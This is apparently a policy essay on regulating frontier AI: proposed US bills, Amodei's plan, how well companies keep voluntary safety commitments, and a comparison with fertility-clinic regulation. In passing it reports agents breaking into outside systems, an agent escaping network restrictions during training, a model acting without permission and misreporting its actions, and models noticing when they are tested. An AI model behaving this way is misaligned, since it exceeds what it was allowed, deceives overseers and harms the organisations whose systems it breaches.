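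The threat of suspension matters because the ordinary fines are small relative to revenue. Even the smallest company in the top tier, with revenue of $5 billion over three years, takes in about $4.6 million a day. It could pay the maximum fine for one violation every day and keep more than three-quarters of its revenue. But prosecutors could allege several violations or ask a court to order compliance, and a company that willfully defied an emergency order would also face criminal charges.

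The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The sponsors' summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws it targets. General laws and laws protecting children would still apply. Developers would gain a single set of rules, but if the Commerce Department enforced them weakly, California could no longer fill the gap with its own requirements.

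Another bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to keep a working way to shut down their most advanced systems, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* The proposed Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for tracking AI agents. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz are revising a broader safety bill from 2023.

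Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump can veto what they pass. If every member votes, overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Wiblin counts 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 Democratic representatives, so a strong law would need many Republican votes. He sees some signs that narrower measures, such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection and kill switches, could win those votes.

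### Permission and prohibition

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer may release a model unless the government stops it. Under an approval system, like the one for drugs, the developer would have to wait for an agency's permission. China comes closest to such a system. Since 2023 it has required chatbots offered to the public to pass a security assessment and register before launch, though officials there care a good deal about forbidden political content. In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025 that developers be required to put advanced models through an Energy Department testing program before deploying them, with a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations.

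David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, calls this kind of review a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licenses. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes his warning that models would wait in line while China won the race. The wait would depend on how many models needed approval. If six developers each released four major models a year, two teams could review them all by spending four weeks on each. If every small update also needed approval, the delays could be as bad as Sacks expects.

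Approval before training is harder to design because there is no model to test yet. An agency would have to judge the developer's plans, its security and the record of its earlier models. By refusing approval, the agency could prevent a dangerous model from being built, and therefore from being stolen, but it could also block a useful model based on a guess.

On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a plan to ban superintelligence permanently. Their summary defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that is capable enough to dominate people, for instance by overthrowing the government. They had not introduced a bill by mid-September.

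A ban would avoid the question of how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, but somebody would still have to decide which models it covered. A model can be superhuman at mathematics and worse than an ordinary office worker at other tasks. A ban on models that are better than people at even one task would cover models already on sale, while a model could become very dangerous before it met a definition that required it to be better at everything. The part of the definition about dominating people is closer to the real worry, but harder to test safely.

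### Amodei's plan

Amodei's plan lies between the FRONTIER Act and a full approval system. In June 2026 he asked for compulsory testing for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, goes further and proposes that federal law follow five principles:

1. Developers assess a new model's risks before they train it or use it inside the company, not just before they sell it. They disclose serious incidents to the public.
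2. Government agencies, or private organizations that they license, test every frontier model. The government can block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with much the same access as employees, as bank supervisors do at large banks.
4. A developer waits, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to help build its successors. Work on safety would be exempt.
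5. An agency decides which safeguards a model needs at each level of capability, and blocks models that lack them.

The fourth principle, a waiting period, is the most unusual. Amodei worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors with less and less human involvement. He compares the waiting period to the control rods that slow a nuclear reaction. If a company takes a year to produce each new model, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle by about a quarter at most. If AI has cut the cycle to 30 days, the same wait could make it four times as long. The rule would therefore slow development most when it was fastest, although companies could keep working with their older models during the wait.

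The fifth principle would also go further than the FRONTIER Act. Under the Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model only if a catastrophe were already threatening, whereas Amodei's agency could block a model because its safeguards did not match its abilities. That power is much closer to licensing, and it gives officials more discretion, which they could use well or badly.

Anthropic has itself adopted parts of the plan. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and it will wait 14 days after training a model before using it for research into greater capabilities. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. On the same day, Altman and Brockman of OpenAI proposed limiting how far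 AI may surpass people and raising the limits as safety methods improve. They did not explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

Anthropic's lobbying has been more cautious than its chief executive's essays. The draft bill it circulated in Congress would have had the Commerce Department ask a court to block a model, and would have overridden some state laws. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, replied to critics that the draft left out some ideas the company was still working on, and promised to revise the part on state laws. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was unpersuaded. Anthropic had always said that Congress should override state laws only in return for a very strong federal standard, and he did not think the draft offered one. Casar, objecting to Amodei's plan, wrote,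 "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's* (2026).

### Would the rules shut out smaller rivals?

Sacks calls the plan regulatory capture. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argues that the rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that would not work for the many small custom models businesses are starting to use. Trump had made nearly the opposite complaint in September, writing that strong regulation would drive the industry's leaders "into oblivion and bankruptcy". The plan's effect on smaller rivals varies by provision.

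Embedded evaluators would probably be the heaviest burden on smaller developers. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, to act as an evaluator. A developer just large enough to enter the FRONTIER Act's second tier has annual revenue of about $17 million and spends around $333 million a year on AI. It could hire fewer evaluators than Anthropic, but even one team with the right skills would be a serious expense. A law could reduce the burden by requiring embedded evaluators only at the largest companies, or by having the government pay the evaluators.

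Low thresholds would hurt small companies too. Amodei says that the regulation Anthropic supports falls entirely or disproportionately on frontier companies. But Hot Air points out that Anthropic's draft bill set its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, about 1 percent of what today's leading models take to train and a tenth of the threshold in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. This is the best evidence for Sacks's charge. The EU uses the same number, so the choice may have a more innocent explanation, but a newcomer would face the cost of complying either way.

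The FRONTIER Act burdens small rivals much less. A business that trains its own small model has no duties under it, and only companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI need an IVO. In *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, Amuse on X worries more about a shortage of IVOs, because a growing company could lose months waiting for one. But Sacks's worry about custom models has some basis in the bill's wording, which counts the operations used in a model's original training as well as those used in later changes. A company that downloaded a very large model and adapted it for hospitals might therefore count as a frontier developer, even if the adaptation cost only a few thousand dollars. Congress could fix this by counting only the company's own operations.

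The waiting period would mainly burden the leading companies. A company gains most from using its new model for research if that model is better than anything its rivals have, so a leader would give up more by waiting than a company that is catching up. Much would depend on whether the law required comparing the new model with the developer's previous one or with the best in the industry. Under the second standard, a smaller rival might never have to wait.

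Safeguard rules could be hardest on companies that let people download their models. Like the rules of an industry body, these rules could be justified on safety grounds and still favor companies that sell access to theirs, such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

Sacks also argues that Anthropic and OpenAI need nobody's permission to slow down. In a September post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he wrote that they have a duopoly at the frontier, so they should "go ahead". This is a fair challenge to companies that call for restraint while racing each other. But each could still fear that the other would speed up, and Sacks opposes relaxing antitrust law to let them coordinate. If their lead were as secure as he believes, they would also have little need for a law that keeps out smaller rivals.

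The economist Alex Tabarrok, whom UA.News cites, doubts the charge for a different reason. He thinks companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of public sight, whereas the debate over AI is public and people are already suspicious of the industry. His argument is more reassuring about the statute than about the years of technical rule-making that would follow it.

Some critics of Amodei want more public regulation because they distrust him. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition encourages recklessness, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

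### Regulating companies, models or uses

Ball, who designed the opt-in certificates that would protect developers from lawsuits, also co-wrote *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) with Ramakrishnan. They propose regulating companies according to their size, and suggest that the rules might cover any developer whose yearly spending on AI research or computing passes a set amount. That would include perhaps five to ten companies in the United States. The rules would address everything risky that a company does, including how it guards its research secrets and whether an employee could sabotage its safety systems.

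Critics of compute thresholds mainly argue that the number of operations used to train a model is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. In September 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The same month, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by working on each question for longer. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at programming, although its training almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

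The operations are also hard to count. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a training run that failed halfway. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to count the operations used for the generated data and the failed run. States might decide differently, and companies would have a reason to arrange their training to stay just under the threshold. Spending is easier to check because companies already keep accounts, although they might still argue about which expenses count as AI spending.

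Many opponents of both approaches would regulate how AI is used instead. The same model can write a poem or a fraudulent email, and they think the law should punish the fraud and leave developers free to experiment. This works well for a bank that uses a model to decide on loans, because the bank knows its customers and can answer for its decisions. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that rules on uses also hold back developers, since a business that faces heavy paperwork for using AI may decide not to buy it. They cite the EU AI Act and similar state bills, which can burden thousands of businesses, while a rule for developers would burden a few.

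Rules on uses also come too late for some of the worst dangers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before any customer could use them. A thief could steal a model's weights before anyone had used the model lawfully, and a terrorist would ignore the rules. For frontier risks, the developer is often the only party that could have prevented the harm and that a regulator can easily find. Regulating uses makes more sense for decisions such as hiring and lending, where the harm depends on how a business applies an ordinary model.

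Regulation aimed at large companies could miss a small one that builds something dangerous. If training methods keep getting cheaper, a company could match last year's leading model while spending far too little for the rules to apply. To guard against this, the FRONTIER Act applies its basic duties to any developer above 10²⁶ operations, but its heavier duties apply only to developers with both high spending and high revenue. A laboratory that had spent $10 billion and sold nothing would escape the audits and the IVO, however capable its model was. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* also points out that officials could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. If a dangerous model took only 10²⁵ operations to train, Congress would have to amend the law before even the basic duties applied to its developer.

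## Whether companies keep promises that no one can enforce

Congress has not yet passed the FRONTIER Act or anything like it, so whether American developers keep their safety promises depends mostly on the developers themselves and on what a few states can enforce. A developer may make a promise sincerely and still break it when a rival is about to release a better model. Economists study this temptation with a simple game.

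### The temptation to cut corners

Suppose two developers are each preparing a new model, and each can either test it carefully or cut corners. The table shows their profits in billions of dollars, with the first developer's listed first.

| | Second developer is careful | Second developer cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| First developer is careful | 8, 8 | 3, 10 |
| First developer cuts corners | 10, 3 | 5, 5 |

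If the second developer is careful, the first earns $10 billion by cutting corners and $8 billion by being careful. If the second cuts corners, the first earns $5 billion by doing the same and $3 billion by being careful. Cutting corners therefore earns the first developer an extra $2 billion whatever the second does. The second faces the same choice, so both cut corners and earn $5 billion each, although each would have earned $8 billion if both had been careful. They could promise each other to be careful, but the promise would not change any of these profits, so each would still earn more by cutting corners.

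A penalty would change these payoffs. Suppose corner-cutting is detected with probability *q*, and the developer then loses *F*. Cutting corners now brings 10 − *qF* against a careful rival and 5 − *qF* against a careless one, so being careful is the better choice in both cases if *qF* is greater than 2. With a penalty of $10 billion, the chance of detection must exceed 20 percent. The most that California can seek for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, so even if detection were certain, the state would have to prove more than 2,000 violations to make the penalty large enough.

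The penalty can be a fall in the share price instead of a fine. Before Anthropic sold shares to the public, CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* put the company's expected value above $1 trillion. A 1 percent fall in the share price of a company worth $1 trillion costs its owners $10 billion. Some executives would also rather give up $2 billion than break their word. Sometimes the table is wrong because customers notice the carelessness and leave. If the game is a fair guide, developers will find it hardest to keep promises about expensive precautions that outsiders cannot see.

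### The commitments of 2023

The voluntary commitments that President Biden obtained from AI companies are one way to test this. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in 2024. The eight commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights from theft, and reporting publicly on what the models could do.

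Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence from before the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

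The average score was 52 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 percent, while Apple scored 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, and no other company scored above 54 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A company could score zero and still have kept its promise. Wang and colleagues gave a point only if a company had published enough evidence, so a company that protected its model weights well but said nothing about it scored the same as one that left them exposed. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the signatories had never agreed to publish such evidence, and a detailed account of security could help someone steal the weights. A few signatories hardly develop models at all. Other scores are probably too high. Fourteen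 companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either.

The differences between indicators are more informative than the average. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. Only Google and Inflection could show that they had given their trust and safety teams real resources or authority, and only Anthropic disclosed a program for detecting threats from its own staff. This is roughly what the game predicts, but the study measures disclosure, so it cannot show how many companies took these precautions without disclosing them. It also cannot show whether companies would have done the same without signing.

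Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, listing what they did about each one. The signatories of the 2026 accord did not take up that idea.

### How developers revise their frameworks

A developer can avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023. The May 2025 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still described the framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels".

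By then Anthropic had already dropped a smaller promise. In 2023 it had promised to define its fourth level of safeguards before any of its models needed the third. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the third level in May 2025, Obsolete objected in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the company had not defined the fourth. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, and the company later added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth level. But Anthropic had also promised tests that would give early warning of those capabilities, and that policy did not include them. The change appeared in a marked-up copy on Anthropic's website, but the main list of revisions did not mention it.

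Anthropic has been more open about other lapses. When it revised its safety policy in October 2024, it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and, in other tests, had not used some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The revision also extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, to avoid rushed testing.

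The revision of February 24, 2026 was much larger, because it removed the central pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the new version, attributes the change to a collective action problem. The company argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

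The game supports only part of this argument. A lone careful developer earns 3 instead of 5, which explains why a company would not want to be the only careful one. It does not follow that the world is safer if the company cuts corners too. That depends on how reckless its rivals are and on whether its presence at the frontier makes them safer. Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing that its presence makes rivals safer, though the belief may be correct.

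Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons for the change. Its thresholds had been much harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. The company also said that the federal government had done little and that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, had concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

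Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". It also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. By July 8, 2026, it had revised the policy four more times, according to the latest version. One revision gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of Anthropic's governance structure, power to approve the choice of outside reviewers.

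The February policy also contains promises that depend on competitors. Anthropic promises to match or exceed its rivals' precautions, and to delay its own models until it can, if it has strong evidence that every rival with a comparably powerful model can show that it has contained catastrophic risk. In the game, a promise like this can work. A rival that expects Anthropic to copy its choice will choose to be careful, because it gets 8 if both are careful and 5 if neither is. But Anthropic has to know what the rival is doing, and the company concedes that it will often lack this information. The rival also has to believe that Anthropic will keep its promise.

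Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that Anthropic's record now makes it harder to believe companies will keep promises that no one can enforce. Mowshowitz thanks the company for announcing the change in policy before it broke the old pledge, but argues that people had relied on that pledge and that both labs and governments will find future agreements harder. Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the new policy, thinks the old one's specific commitments were a mistake. The new policy may well be better, but other developers would still be sensible to discount Anthropic's next promise, and this weakens conditional promises in particular.

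One threshold in the new policy is AI speeding up AI research so much that a year brings two years' worth of progress. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models. Under the 2025 pledge, reaching a dangerous threshold meant holding back until adequate safeguards were ready. The new policy instead calls for ambitious security research, comprehensive records of the company's AI development, and closer checks on how its models behave, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). These precautions are substantial, but none requires Anthropic to stop. The company said it was still "evaluating the implications".

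OpenAI has also loosened its framework to take account of what rivals release. Until April 2025, it said it would not release any model above "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a high-risk model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released something similar. Fortune also reported that OpenAI would address the use of its models in political campaigns mainly through its terms of service and by monitoring users. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said the same update brought "stronger requirements" for reducing risks in practice. Both descriptions can be true, because a model with dangerous abilities may present only a moderate risk once it has good safeguards. But outsiders can check a fixed risk limit more easily than a company's judgment that its safeguards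 are good enough.

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra, a model it had released, had reached the critical level in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find new security flaws and work out how to attack well-defended systems without human help. The old ceiling might have kept the model off the market, depending on how far OpenAI's safeguards reduced the danger. OpenAI had also shortened its testing before releases, as Thomas noted in his case for an industry body, so it had less time to measure that reduction.

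### Restraint without a legal duty

Later that month, however, OpenAI called off the release of the model's successor, Astra 6.1, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in tests, Astra 6.1 sometimes continued with a task without asking the user's permission, or used outside tools when this was unsafe. It also misreported its actions more often than its predecessor did. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, 2026).

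OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra was costly, because the new model was better at finishing complicated tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company looked for the cause of the problem while continuing to refine the model. No law required OpenAI to wait, so the decision is good evidence that a developer's internal standards can stop a launch, even in a close race.

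OpenAI's decision to hold back an agent that exceeded its instructions and then gave a false account of its work is weaker evidence about whether companies will take precautions that protect only people who are not their customers. Businesses do not want such an agent, so OpenAI might have lost customers by releasing it.

The public might easily never have heard about the Astra 6.1 decision, which the Wall Street Journal reported on September 28 and OpenAI confirmed the same day. A developer that quietly abandons a dangerous model gets no credit for it, so the public record probably understates how often companies hold models back. Wang and colleagues' scores have a similar weakness.

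Companies have also disclosed embarrassing failures. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, in which its agents exploited previously unknown software flaws, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Anthropic later disclosed its four cases of Claude models entering other organizations' systems. The companies had some reason to speak first, because a victim that finds traces of a break-in may publicize it, which means the chance of detection in the game was already high.

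OpenAI's response to an incident on September 20 is better evidence of candor. An agent that was supposed to train offline found a gap in the company's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system alerted staff after 15 minutes, and they stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI could probably have kept this quiet, since the agent seems to have done no harm outside the company, but it published an account within five days. It also halted training, evaluations and the use of tools with its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions.

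Developers may not disclose every case, and their numbers are hard to compare. A company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than a careless one, and will look worse if both publish what they find. California also requires large developers to report critical incidents to the state, though not to the public. Officials would learn of the worst cases anyway, which may have made some public disclosures easier. Outside investigators can sometimes supply the missing information, but usually only with a company's cooperation.

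Anthropic has kept some nonbinding promises too. In February 2026 it set a goal of building a system that could find ways around its biological-weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program, who earn rewards for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as met on October 6, almost three months early. Anthropic set the goal and graded the result itself, but its test was fairly definite, since the system's findings had to be more substantial than those from the bounties.

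Companies sometimes do more than they promised. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read Anthropic's October prospectus as saying that the company would let evaluators work inside it but would otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did. By early December, Anthropic had postponed training its next model anyway. A company can reverse such a decision as freely as it made it, but the decision is still evidence against the view that developers do only what the law or their rivals force them to do.

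### How a promise can acquire legal force

SB 53 already turns a developer's voluntary framework into a legal duty. Companies have responded by writing separate documents for legal compliance. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how it meets Californian and European rules. OpenAI's older framework remains the basis for its safety work and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic likewise keeps a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Separate documents are a reasonable way to deal with several laws at once, but they may also mean that California cannot enforce a developer's most ambitious promises.

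Laws against deception cover what a company tells the public in any document, and can make it describe its current policy truthfully, but they don't stop it from changing that policy. Suppose a developer advertises that it tests every model for 30 days before release, and then releases one after ten days of testing. It has made a false statement that could matter to customers, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could sue. But if the developer had changed its website before the release to promise only ten days of testing, it would not have deceived anyone about that model.

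The FTC is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest developers. It began the inquiry in the summer of 2026 and sent both companies compulsory demands for documents in October, CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports. Each demand is more than 50 pages long. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, the agency wants records of past incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, and plans to question senior executives under oath.

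The FTC can demand a developer's internal records and compare them with its marketing materials. In the game, this raises the chance of detection, because an outside researcher who doubts a claim about testing can only ask for evidence. The agency can also act against unfair practices, and has done so against companies that failed to take reasonable measures to secure customers' data. It could try the same argument against a developer that failed to contain its agents, regardless of what the developer had promised.

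The penalty for a first deception may be small. The FTC usually obtains an order that forbids the company to do it again, and heavy fines follow only if the company breaks the order. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has suggested that developers should be liable for harm when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests end up hacking somebody. He also belongs to the White House's task force on AI. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes the task force as more interested in American leadership than in regulation. State officials may be less patient, as eight attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws in the same week.

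Investors can also enforce honesty. A company that sells shares to the public must describe its business and its risks in a prospectus, and shareholders can sue if an important statement is false. They have already sued companies for exaggerating what their AI can do. Mondaq's *Not Just Copyright Litigation* describes a case that a federal court in California dismissed because the company's statements were either forecasts with suitable warnings or "puffery", meaning praise too vague to mislead anyone. A lawsuit over a promise of "robust" safeguards could fail because the court considers the promise puffery. Congress gave companies' forecasts special protection but excluded those made in initial public offerings. Courts, however, have a similar rule of their own for forecasts with clear warnings.

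A company therefore has more reason to give warnings in a prospectus than to make promises. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic told investors that it could not guarantee adequate safeguards and that its models' awareness of being tested limits how well it can assess their safety. It called its safety work "resource-intensive" but did not say how much it spends on it. A shareholder who had read these warnings would struggle to claim later that Anthropic had promised a safe model.

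But the warnings can be informative. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterward. A week later it added that this had already happened. On November 10 it disclosed that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated research, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. The threat of a shareholder lawsuit probably made Anthropic more careful to keep the prospectus up to date. An outside review may also have contributed. Five days before the disclosure, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold.

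Legal pressure could also make companies less open. The FTC is asking about incidents that the companies largely disclosed themselves, and developers who see this might disclose less or look less hard for problems. A mandatory reporting rule, like the 72-hour deadline in the FRONTIER Act, would reduce the advantage of staying silent about serious incidents. But developers would still decide how closely to monitor their models, and any incidents they failed to detect would go unreported.

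## Reproductive medicine: professional guidance compared with state licensing

Fertility clinics have worked for decades under safety promises like those AI developers now make, and the results can be measured in births. Their main treatment is in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors collect eggs, fertilize them in a laboratory and place one or more embryos in the womb. American and British clinics use much the same techniques, but American clinics mostly follow professional guidance, while British clinics need a license from the state.

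### The two systems

In the United States, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) writes guidance for doctors, and its affiliate, the Society for Assisted Reproductive Technology (SART), collects results from member clinics. ASRM's *Guidance on the limits to the number of embryos to transfer* (2021) warns that SART may audit a clinic with far more twins and triplets than average, and may expel the clinic if it keeps ignoring the limits.

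A doctor expelled from ASRM can keep practicing with a state license. In 2008 a California doctor, Michael Kamrava, transferred 12 embryos to a patient, who then gave birth to octuplets. ASRM expelled him in 2009, but he could keep practicing until the state's medical board revoked his license in 2011.

Federal law adds little. A 1992 law requires clinics to report their success rates each year to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Assisted Reproductive Technology Regulation and Oversight*. The CDC's annual report lists clinics that don't report as non-reporting, and 48 clinics either sent no data for 2021 or did not approve its publication. Two private organizations accredit embryo laboratories, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets rules on screening donors for infections, and the states license doctors. Carter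 Snead and Yuval Levin, in a brief for the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative research institute, call the 1992 law "toothless" and point out that new fertility procedures escape the rules that apply to new drugs.

Parliament created the British regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), in 1990 and decides what it may license. The HFEA licenses and inspects every clinic, verifies data on all treatments and can suspend a license. Fees from clinics pay for most of its work, as the HFEA's *Fertility treatment 2024* (2026) explains.

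### Why clinics transferred several embryos

In Britain in 2024, each embryo transferred had, on average, a 30 percent chance of becoming a baby. If the chances are independent, transferring two embryos gives a 51 percent chance of at least one baby (1 − 0.7²), and transferring three gives about 66 percent. A patient comparing clinics' published success rates would naturally prefer one that transfers three.

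Transferring more than one embryo produces many twins and triplets. With two embryos, the chance that both survive is 9 percent, so more than one birth in six is a twin birth. With three, a third of births are twins or triplets. These figures assume that each embryo's survival is independent, which isn't true of embryos from the same patient, but multiple births do become more common as more embryos are transferred.

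According to HFEA's *Multiple births in fertility treatment 2019* (2022), twins are seven times more likely than single babies to die shortly after birth and have six times the risk of cerebral palsy. About 60 percent of British IVF twins were born before 37 weeks, compared with 9 percent of single babies. Mothers of twins are also more likely to develop dangerously high blood pressure or to hemorrhage.

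The choice of statistic can strengthen or weaken this temptation. The HFEA reports births per embryo transferred. On that measure, the clinic in the example scores 30 percent if it transfers one embryo and only 25.5 percent if it transfers two, so it gains nothing by taking the risk. The American law was meant to help patients choose a clinic, but publishing success per attempt may also have rewarded clinics for transferring more embryos.

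It is hard to tell how much of the problem competition caused, because patients who paid for their own treatment also wanted several embryos transferred. A second attempt costs thousands of dollars, while an insurer or a public health service usually pays most of the hospital bill for premature twins. *Impact of in vitro fertilization state mandates for third party insurance coverage*, a 2016 analysis of American states, reports that 29.0 percent of births were multiple where the law required insurers to cover IVF, compared with 32.8 percent elsewhere. In Britain, between 2015 and 2019, the multiple birth rate for patients aged 18 to 34 on their first cycle was 5 percent if the National Health Service (NHS) paid and 9 percent if they paid themselves, although private patients were no more likely to have a baby.

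### What happened to twins and triplets

ASRM and SART issued their first limits in 1998 and lowered them in six updates between 2004 and 2017. For most of that period, the guidance accepted transferring more than one embryo in all but the most promising patients under 35. The 2017 version recommended a single embryo, grown for five or six days, for every patient under 38 with a good chance of success. ASRM's *Multiple gestation associated with infertility therapy* (2021) gives this history and the birth rates.

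Britain moved in larger steps. In 2003 the HFEA limited three-embryo transfers to patients aged 40 or over, apart from exceptional cases. In 2007 it began a campaign called "One at a time", and from 2009 it expected each clinic to keep its multiple birth rate below a target, which it lowered in stages to 10 percent. Each clinic wrote its own plan to meet the target, and inspectors reviewed the plan. Hadfield and Clark want a similar arrangement for AI, in which the government chooses the outcome and private experts choose the method.

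| Year | Multiple births among American IVF births | Multiple births among British IVF births |
|---|---|---|
| 1990s | Twins over 30%, triplets or more 7% (1998) | About 28% (early 1990s) |
| 2014 | Twins 23%, women under 38 only | 14.4% |
| 2017–2018 | Twins 9.7%, triplets or more 0.2% (2018) | Below 10% for the first time (2017) |
| 2019 | – | 6% |
| 2024 | Twins 2.6%, triplets 0.04% | 3.2% (preliminary) |

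The latest American figures come from ASRM's *For the First Time, More Than 100,000 Babies Born Through IVF* (2026). They are remarkably good, though they cover only SART's members. They also make an older argument for copying Britain out of date. That argument, made by Steve Calandrillo and Chryssa Deliganis and summarized in The Regulatory Review's *The Wild West of Fertility Clinics*, relied partly on a multiple birth rate above 30 percent.

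American multiple-birth rates can look much worse in some official reports because the CDC counts infants instead of births. Each twin birth adds two infants, so the share of infants who are twins is nearly double the share of births that produce twins. Sunderam, Kissin and colleagues (2022), in *Assisted Reproductive Technology Surveillance*, found that 21.4 percent of American IVF infants born in 2018 were twins, triplets or more, which is consistent with roughly one IVF birth in nine being a multiple birth.

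The United States caught up with Britain in reducing multiple births, but the delay meant more of them in the meantime. American clinics reported about 74,000 IVF deliveries from procedures in 2018. At that volume, each additional percentage point in the multiple birth rate meant about 740 more families with twins or triplets every year. The gap in 2014 was probably several points, although the American figure for that year covers younger women, who have more twins.

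### Guidance or better freezing?

Clinics could not easily transfer one embryo at a time until they could keep the others alive. If a clinic in the earlier example transfers one embryo and freezes the second for a later attempt, the chance of a baby over both attempts is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3, which is again 51 percent, but without the risk that both embryos develop into twins. If freezing kills half the embryos, the combined chance falls to about 40 percent, and transferring both at once looks much more attractive.

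Vitrification, a fast-freezing method, spread through clinics in the late 2000s and made freezing far safer. Laboratories also became better at growing embryos for five or six days, which made it easier to pick the strongest.

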